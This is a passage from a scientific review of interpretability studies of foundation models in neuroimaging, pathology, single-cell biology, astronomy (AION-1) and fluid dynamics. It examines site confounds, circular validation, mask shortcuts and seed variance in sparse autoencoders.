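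Tao and colleagues then tested an extreme case, with healthy participants from one site and patients from another. A classifier using SwiFT embeddings separated the two groups perfectly. It also perfectly separated the healthy participants by site, so it could separate the original groups without any information about ADHD. When both sites contributed patients and controls, accuracy fell to 61 per cent, below the 73 per cent expected from labelling everyone healthy.

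Differences between sites can also produce matches with physical measurements. SwiFT embeddings explained 20 per cent of the variance in how strongly activity in different brain regions is correlated. After a standard correction called ComBat, which adjusts the average and spread of the data from each site, they explained only 1 per cent. The correction may also have removed some real biological differences, since participants' ages and diagnoses differed between sites.

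ComBat did not remove all information about the site. For BrainLM, it lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the site to 28 per cent, the same as always guessing the largest site, but a nonlinear classifier still reached 64 per cent. Tao and colleagues say that the correction left diagnosis accuracy essentially unchanged. For SwiFT, however, the linear classifier's diagnosis accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, as one would expect if it had partly relied on the site.

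### Holding out whole sites

In a site-held-out test, researchers train a classifier on data from all sites but one, test it on the remaining site, and repeat this for each site. Suppose hospital A supplies 80 patients and 20 controls, hospital B supplies 20 patients and 80 controls, and a feature is active on every scan from A and no scan from B. Across both hospitals, the feature's AUROC for the disease is 0.80. At a third hospital with a single scanner, the feature has about the same value for everyone, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

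Researchers have to calculate the score from comparisons within each held-out site. If they pooled predictions from all sites into one AUROC, differences between hospitals could raise it again. Each held-out site also needs both patients and controls. Two sites in ADHD-200 supplied 148 controls and no patients, so researchers cannot use them to test whether a classifier separates the two groups. None of the four settings that Tao and colleagues designed holds out a site.

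Testing on a held-out site does not rule out differences between patients and controls that occur at every site. For example, children with ADHD may move more in any scanner, so a feature that tracks movement would still pass the test. Researchers would also have to match patients and controls on measured movement.

Donhauser and colleagues used the same principle when they tested their probes on separate experiments, and the OPTIMA test applies it to one held-out cohort. A larger test may be possible for Alzheimer's. The trade publication GEN reports that a clinical study called SANDBOX is using Pleiades at 15 sites in the United Kingdom. If the team froze the 11 fragment-length quantities now, it could test them separately at each site that recruits both patients and controls.

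### Tissue hypotheses in pathologists' words

Classifiers that read microscope slides of tumours raise the same questions, but pathologists already have a large vocabulary for what the slides show. Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, use that vocabulary as the dictionary. Their method, SCOPE, has 989 directions, each computed from a phrase such as "signet ring cell" by a model trained on matching images and text. It writes a slide's embedding $x$ as a sparse sum of these directions $d_j$ with activations $z_j$. The classifier's score then splits into

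$$w^{\top}x+b=\sum_j z_j\,(w^{\top}d_j)+\text{remainder}+b ,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights and offset. Each term of the sum is one phrase's contribution, and a language model turns the average contributions into a short description. SCOPE can suggest a new link between known structures and a disease, but it cannot find a structure that has no name.

The team checked the method on 11 tumour classes whose appearance is well known. A language model compared each description with a reference approved by a pathologist and gave it an F1 score, which combines the share of claims that are correct with the share of known traits recovered. SCOPE averaged 0.50, against 0.09 for random phrases and 0.11 for a method that scored every phrase by its similarity to the image. A pathologist graded 47 descriptions by the same rules, and the grades correlated with the language model's at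 0.87.

An accurate classifier did not guarantee a good description. The team tried three image-text models. All three gave classifiers with AUROCs above 0.86, but the descriptions scored 0.50, 0.27 and 0.22. Some errors came from the embeddings, where the phrases "clear nucleus" and "corp rond" had nearly identical directions even though they describe different things.

The team also applied the classifiers to tumours from CPTAC, a separate collection. Descriptions of two types of lung cancer scored at least as well on CPTAC as on the original data. The score for one type of breast cancer fell from 0.52 to 0.31, and the score for one type of colorectal cancer fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Lazard and colleagues note that the breast and colon cohorts were much smaller and may not have included every known trait.

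They then generated 34 hypotheses about how molecular differences between tumours affect tissue, but nobody has yet validated these as a set. In a repeated run on the known classes, only about 47 per cent of the claims matched the reference, though some of the others may have been true details that the reference left out. The new hypotheses could be less reliable, because some come from classifiers with AUROCs barely above 0.6.

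The hypothesis for head and neck tumours caused by human papillomavirus includes densely packed "basaloid" cells and many immune cells, which agrees with two earlier studies. But it also includes surface crusting and a resemblance to basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. These details may come from the skin-disease images in the teaching material that supplied the phrases. Lazard and colleagues suggest asking experts to grade the proposed traits in new patients and testing whether the grades predict the class.

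### Association, replication and perturbation

Such a study would replicate the association, as the OPTIMA test did for fragment length. Replication cannot expose a fault that both cohorts share, such as a longer delay before patients' blood is processed, but researchers can expose it by assigning a perturbation at random.

Geneformer shows how far apart these kinds of evidence can be. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* tested its features in three ways:

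| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Do a feature's top genes match an entry in a biological database? | Yes for 52.4% of features |
| Does removing a feature from the model affect its matching genes more than others? | Yes, by a median factor of 2.36 for 50 well-annotated features |
| Does suppressing a regulator gene in real cells change the features for its targets specifically? | Yes for 3 of 48 regulators |

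The first test measures association, and the second shows only what the model uses. The third used cells that had been experimentally altered, and most of the model's apparent knowledge of gene regulation disappeared. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, two or three successes among 48 would be expected by chance. Training the dictionary on cells from several tissues raised the number of successes only to five. The paper concludes that the model learned which genes are active together but little about which genes control others, although incomplete lists of targets could also have lowered the count.

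Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, reached a similar conclusion by removing features and following the effects through Geneformer and scGPT. The predicted direction of change matched gene-suppression experiments 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing.

A perturbation experiment shows that the perturbation caused the feature's response, but the name proposed for the feature can still be wrong. Knocking out junction genes also spreads cells apart, so the response of the adherens-junction feature could reflect either the loss of junctions or the wider spacing between cells. The CRISPR data existed before anyone named the feature, so a new knockout experiment would be a stronger test.

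Researchers can change the nuisance variables experimentally, even though they cannot give people Alzheimer's disease. They could divide each blood sample in two, process one half immediately and the other after a day, and see whether the 11 fragment-length quantities change. They could also scan the same volunteers' brains at several hospitals. If a feature tracks a lasting property of the brain rather than the hospital, it should stay nearly the same across scanners.

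## AION-1: catalogue shortcuts and a component without a known function

A researcher can change one of a model's inputs, leave the rest identical and see how the output changes, which isn't possible with a blood sample. Two 2026 studies ran this kind of test on AION-1, a foundation model for astronomy, and each found a different problem with checking a model against physical measurements.

Parker, Lanusse and colleagues (2025) trained AION-1 on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars from five surveys. Its 39 kinds of input include images, spectra and single numbers such as a galaxy's brightness in one colour. Software converts each input into tokens, and the model learned to predict hidden tokens from visible ones.

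Many of these inputs were computed from raw observations. For galaxies in the DESI Legacy Surveys, a program called Tractor finds the sources in each image and fits a simple shape to each one. This processing produces the catalogue's brightnesses, sizes and ellipticities, as well as a mask, a second image that marks where the sources are. AION-1 therefore learned from both the galaxy images and Tractor's measurements of them.

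### Moving the mask

In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested what happens when the mask and the image disagree. He moved the mask 25 pixels to one side in a 96-pixel-wide image and left the image itself unchanged. The median estimate of brightness in green light fell from 6.71 to 1.55 nanomaggies, the survey's unit. For a typical galaxy, the estimate changed by 79 per cent.

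Almost any change to a network's input alters its output a little, so Kendiukhov also tried a placebo, a change that should not matter. He moved the galaxy's recorded position on the sky by 250 of the 1,024 steps that AION-1 uses to represent it. The table gives the size of each effect as a multiple of the normal spread of the estimate.

| Estimated quantity | Mask moved | Another galaxy's mask | Placebo |
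|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, green | 0.630 | 0.110 | 0.0004 |
| Brightness, near infrared | 20.55 | 9.83 | 0.0047 |
| Size | 1.313 | 0.718 | 0.0025 |
| Ellipticity | 0.435 | 0.931 | 0.0036 |
| Redshift | 0.580 | 0.312 | 0.0028 |

Changing the mask had 110 to 4,400 times the effect of the placebo. But the placebo is a weak control because it changes only one token, whereas moving the mask changes many.

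Blended galaxies, which overlap in the image, provide a stricter test. Survey software must decide which light belongs to which galaxy. Kendiukhov gave the model each image with two genuine masks, one marking only the central galaxy and the other also marking its neighbours. The two masks differed in 28 to 39 per cent of their tokens. If AION-1 added up the light under the mask, including the neighbours should have raised its estimate by about 1.05 nanomaggies, but the estimate fell by 0.016.

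The model's estimate depends mainly on whether the mask marks a source at the centre of the image. Shrinking the mask by five pixels also made the estimate collapse, while enlarging it by ten pixels hardly changed the estimate.

Wrong catalogue numbers reduced accuracy even more. From the image alone, AION-1 estimated green brightness with a typical error of 0.067 magnitudes, or about 6 per cent. Adding the correct brightness in three redder colours halved the error, but adding wrong values raised it to 0.62 magnitudes, a factor of about 1.8 in brightness. Some response to these values is reasonable, because a galaxy's brightness in one colour is related to its brightness in others, but the model was far more accurate with the image alone. A version with 2.7 times as many parameters was more sensitive to a wrong mask.

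### The effect on redshift bins

Errors of this kind matter most when they shift the redshift estimates of many galaxies in the same direction. Cosmologists studying how matter is distributed sort galaxies into bins by redshift and need to know each bin's average redshift. A shared error biases that average because it does not cancel out the way random errors mostly do.

The Rubin Observatory's dark energy collaboration is considering foundation models for its analyses, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026). For one of its main measurements, the error in a bin's average redshift *z* must be no more than 0.003(1 + *z*), which is 0.0036 at *z* = 0.2.

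Kendiukhov examined 5,000 real masks and found that 184 of them (3.68 per cent) marked nothing at the target galaxy's position. All of these galaxies have spectra, so astronomers knew they were there. If 3.68 per cent of the galaxies in a bin have such masks, an average redshift error of about 0.1 among them would use up the whole allowance.

He then took 960 galaxies in four redshift bins and gave 3.68 per cent of them a mask from a real miss. Across 40 random choices of which galaxies to alter, the error in the worst bin was typically 0.71 times the allowance, and it exceeded the allowance in 12 of the 40. Only about 35 galaxies received a bad mask each time, or about nine per bin, so much of the variation comes from the small sample, and the result does not mean that a survey has a 30 per cent chance of failing. In a survey of millions of galaxies the error would be nearly fixed, and this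 test does not show whether it would exceed the allowance.

The result also depends on what a miss looks like. If the misses had been blank masks, the error would have been 2.7 times the allowance, but none of the 184 real misses was blank. Adding the offsets that Kendiukhov measured between masks and galaxy centres raised the worst error to 8.3 times the allowance. He treats that figure as an upper limit, because an irregular galaxy can have an off-centre mask even when nothing is wrong.

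The remedy is simple in this case. Leaving the mask out removed the problem and cost no measurable accuracy.

### Circular agreement

A close match between a feature in AION-1's embeddings and catalogue brightness can be a weak physical check, because the model may have received that same brightness value as an input. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to recover a galaxy's brightness in three colours from the tokens alone, before any layer of the network had processed them, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95.

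Withholding the catalogue numbers during the test only prevents AION-1 from copying them directly from its input. AION-1 learned by predicting hidden catalogue values, so training rewarded it for reproducing them, including their errors. If Tractor regularly assigned some of a neighbour's light to the wrong galaxy, a feature that reproduced this error would match the catalogue better than one that tracked the galaxy's actual light. AlphaEarth's agreement with climate maps has a similar weakness, because climate records were among its training targets.

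Astronomers often test AION-1 against stellar masses and dust estimates from a catalogue called PROVABGS. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a study of AION-1's uncertainties, points out that these values come from fitting models to each galaxy's light and may differ from the true ones. Although AION-1 never received these values, they are derived from the same kinds of measurement as its inputs, so the fits and AION-1 could make the same error.

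A better check uses a measurement that was neither used in training nor directly available from the inputs. For brightness, researchers could add artificial galaxies of known brightness to real survey images, which Kendiukhov names as a possible next test. They could also move the mask and check whether the feature stays the same, as it should if it tracks the galaxy itself.

### Fifteen dictionaries

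Kendiukhov also tested whether a sparse autoencoder could find the part of AION-1's internal state through which the mask acts. He first tried a simpler method, averaging the internal state over many galaxies with correct masks and subtracting the average for moved masks. He then added the difference to the internal state while the model processed a galaxy with a moved mask. This restored 64 per cent of the lost brightness, compared with 13 per cent for a random vector of the same length.

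He then trained 15 dictionaries that differed in size, number of active features and seed. For each dictionary, he combined the features that responded most strongly to a correct mask into a single direction, also of the same length. These directions restored between 26 and 75 per cent. Only two of the 15 did better than the simple subtraction, and only one did better than PCA, which restored 68 to 73 per cent.

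The table shows the percentage restored by the nine dictionaries with 32 active features.

| Features in dictionary | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 62.8 | 63.9 | 45.5 |
| 8,192 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| 32,768 | 54.2 | 69.7 | 52.2 |

Changing only the seed moved the result by up to 18 points. Depending on the seed, someone who trained one small dictionary could have concluded that sparse features match the simple method or fall well short of it. Dictionary size also mattered, since the middle size did worst every time. Kendiukhov adds that training runs on his hardware are not exactly repeatable, so part of the spread would appear even with the same seed.

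Reconstruction error was again no guide: the dictionary that restored the most brightness had the worst reconstruction of all 15.

The comparison favours the simple subtraction because Kendiukhov already knew which galaxies had moved masks, and Peng and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to do worse than simpler methods on known concepts. The spread between seeds is more worrying for discovery, where nobody has a known answer to help identify the good dictionary.

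### How images improve redshift estimates

Zhang and colleagues studied the same model but left out the mask. They froze AION-1, trained a small network to predict redshift from its output for 54,204 galaxies, and tested the network on 13,551 others. With nine catalogue numbers as input, mostly brightnesses, $R^2$ was 0.869. Adding the image raised $R^2$ to 0.931, cutting the unexplained variance almost in half. The true redshifts come from spectra, which the model did not receive in this test, so the improvement is not circular in the way a match with catalogue brightness is.

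When the team replaced each galaxy's image with another galaxy's but kept its catalogue numbers, $R^2$ fell to −0.13, which is worse than guessing the average redshift every time. This complicates Kendiukhov's conclusion that AION-1 prefers catalogue data to pixels, because the wrong image ruined the prediction even though the catalogue numbers were correct. The two studies extract redshift in different ways, but both results fit the simpler explanation that the model handles conflicting inputs badly, whichever one is wrong, because the inputs it learned from nearly always agreed.

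Missing information causes less trouble than a wrong mask. Kendiukhov had registered a prediction that removing the strongest hydrogen line from a spectrum would cause large, predictable redshift errors. The prediction failed because only 1.1 per cent of redshifts went wrong with the better of two ways of reading the estimate. The model's reported uncertainty also increased, as it should, whereas a wrong mask produces a wrong answer without that increase.

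Zhang and colleagues restored the correct internal results one stage at a time to find where the image information enters. AION-1's encoder has 12 successive blocks, each with 12 attention heads that update every token with a weighted mix of information from the others. Restoring the first block's contribution was enough to bring $R^2$ back to 0.931, so the team examined that block's heads.

| | Head 1 | Head 3 |
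|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent, probe $R^2$ | 0.767 (best of 12) | 0.448 (worst) |
| Dust, probe $R^2$ | 0.193 | 0.264 (best) |
| Change in redshift $R^2$ when switched off | −0.0005 | −0.052 |
| Same, for the dustiest fifth of galaxies | −0.002 | −0.108 |

Spatial extent is how far a galaxy's light spreads across the sky. Head 1 encodes it far better than any other head, yet switching that head off hardly changed the predicted redshifts. Replacing a galaxy's Head 1 output with that of another galaxy that had the same redshift but a very different extent also had almost no effect.

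The model does use spatial extent. When the team replaced each image with a small round blob of the same brightness, $R^2$ fell to 0.671 for the most compact fifth of galaxies and to 0.309 for the most extended fifth. Blurring the images instead hurt performance most on compact galaxies. Information about extent is spread across the model. A probe on the other 11 heads recovers extent as well as a probe on Head 1 alone ($R^2$ of 0.771 and 0.767). After the team erased the direction for extent from the block's whole output, a new probe could still recover extent one step later.

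A researcher who ranked components by how well they match a physical quantity would have chosen Head 1 and ignored Head 3.

### What Head 3 does not do

Switching off Head 3 removes about 85 per cent of the gain from adding images, while switching off any other head in the block changes $R^2$ by at most 0.003. When the team instead kept Head 3 and replaced the outputs of the other 11 heads with their averages, $R^2$ was still 0.928.

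The test that kept only Head 3 left the rest of the network running, so it shows that the other 11 heads are dispensable, not that Head 3 is sufficient by itself. When the team replaced Head 3's output with its average instead of zero, $R^2$ fell to 0.832, below the 0.869 for catalogue numbers alone, so removing the head must damage more than the image's contribution. About a quarter of the attention from image tokens in this head goes to the catalogue numbers, so the head may also carry catalogue information that later layers depend on.

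Zhang and colleagues then tested operations that astronomers use or that the head's attention pattern suggested.

| Proposed operation | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring dust in the galaxy | Erasing dust information from the head's output lowers accuracy | No more effect than a control erasure |
| Correcting for dust in the Milky Way | Output varies with the amount of that dust | Correlation of −0.03 |
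| Following the 4000 Å break, a step in galaxy spectra that shifts towards red light with redshift | Attention moves from green to red brightness | No such shift |
| Mapping colour across the galaxy | The head matters most where colour is uneven | It matters less there |
| Reconciling the image with the catalogue | The head matters most where they disagree | Loss in $R^2$ falls from 0.066 to 0.031 as disagreement grows |

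The location of the effect is also odd. In the dustiest galaxies, switching the head off only at the brightest quarter of image patches caused 2 per cent of the full loss. Switching it off at the outer patches, many of which show mostly sky, caused 42 per cent. The loss from the central and outer patches together was less than half the loss from switching it off at all patches. Many patches probably hold overlapping information, so some can replace others.

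The team also ran a test that assumes no particular operation, adding Head 3's output to the representation built from catalogue numbers and fitting a new redshift probe. This closed at most a tenth of the gap to the representation that includes images, so later layers presumably have to process the output further. No single later head accounted for more than 7 per cent of the effect. The team did not test the other layers in each block, which process each token separately.

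### Three explanations

Head 3 might perform an operation that astronomers have not named, which would make it a candidate discovery, or a familiar operation that the tests looked for in the wrong form. Most tests examined one quantity at a time with linear probes, so they could miss a dust correction that depends on redshift and colour together. The dust values also come from PROVABGS fits, so a head that tracked real dust would match them poorly wherever the fits are wrong. Alternatively, the head's computation may have no short description, because training rewards accurate predictions whether or not anyone can summarise how the network makes them.

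Zhang and colleagues say that deciding between such possibilities requires a method that extracts a component's function in a form a scientist can judge. One approach would be to fit formulas of increasing length to the head's output, replace the head with each formula and measure redshift accuracy on new galaxies. The results could be compared with the existing $R^2$ values of 0.832 with a constant in place of the head and 0.931 with the head itself. The fitting would be difficult because the head produces 64 numbers for each of 585 tokens.

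If a short formula restored most of the accuracy, researchers could compare it with known corrections. Simulated galaxies would help because researchers can change their dust, redshift and size separately. A familiar operation in an unexpected form should show up as a recognisable dependence on some combination of these properties.

A formula that matched nothing known would still need to prove useful outside AION-1 before it counted as astronomy rather than a description of one network. It should improve an ordinary redshift method on a survey outside the model's training data. Retraining AION-1 from a different seed, which nobody has reported doing, should also produce a head with the same function.

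The third explanation would gain support if accuracy rose only gradually as the formulas grew longer, and if the division of work among heads varied between training runs. It could never be certain, because failing to find a short formula does not prove that none exists.

The first explanation currently has the least evidence. It is supported only by the failure of the alternatives, and the team tested only the alternatives it thought of.

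### Unfamiliar features from known equations

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) give another reason for caution in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, a study of Walrus, a foundation model that predicts how fluids and similar systems change over time. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 features on one of Walrus's middle layers, then studied simulated shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and form whirls.

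Rosenfeld and Sonnewald ranked the features by how closely their total activation followed enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is rotating. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. About 10 per cent of the features had correlations above 0.30, compared with 1 per cent when the enstrophy values were shuffled in time. They conclude that enstrophy does not single out the features that matter.

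The shuffled null also sets too low a threshold. Enstrophy and most activations change smoothly during a simulation, so successive values are not independent, and shuffling removes that dependence. Shifting the whole enstrophy curve forwards or backwards in time would preserve the dependence and give a fairer threshold.

Early in two simulations with different viscosities, the ten features that ranked highest across all simulations were active in very similar places. This resemblance disappeared later in both simulations, and in a third simulation the features showed little pattern at any time. The features did not match any standard way of dividing up a flow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald cannot tell whether this reflects Walrus or their tools, since they analysed only one layer. They also report no second seed, which is a serious gap given Kendiukhov's results with 15 dictionaries.

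The equations behind these simulations are fully known, so a feature that matches no standard quantity cannot indicate a missing physical law. It could still be a useful new description of turbulence, for which physicists lack a complete theory, but it could equally be a by-product of the network or the dictionary. The evidence for Head 3 is stronger because removing it changes the predictions, whereas Rosenfeld and Sonnewald did not remove any features. But if unrecognisable features appear even when the underlying equations are known, then failing to recognise what Head 3 does is weak evidence that it represents something new about galaxies.
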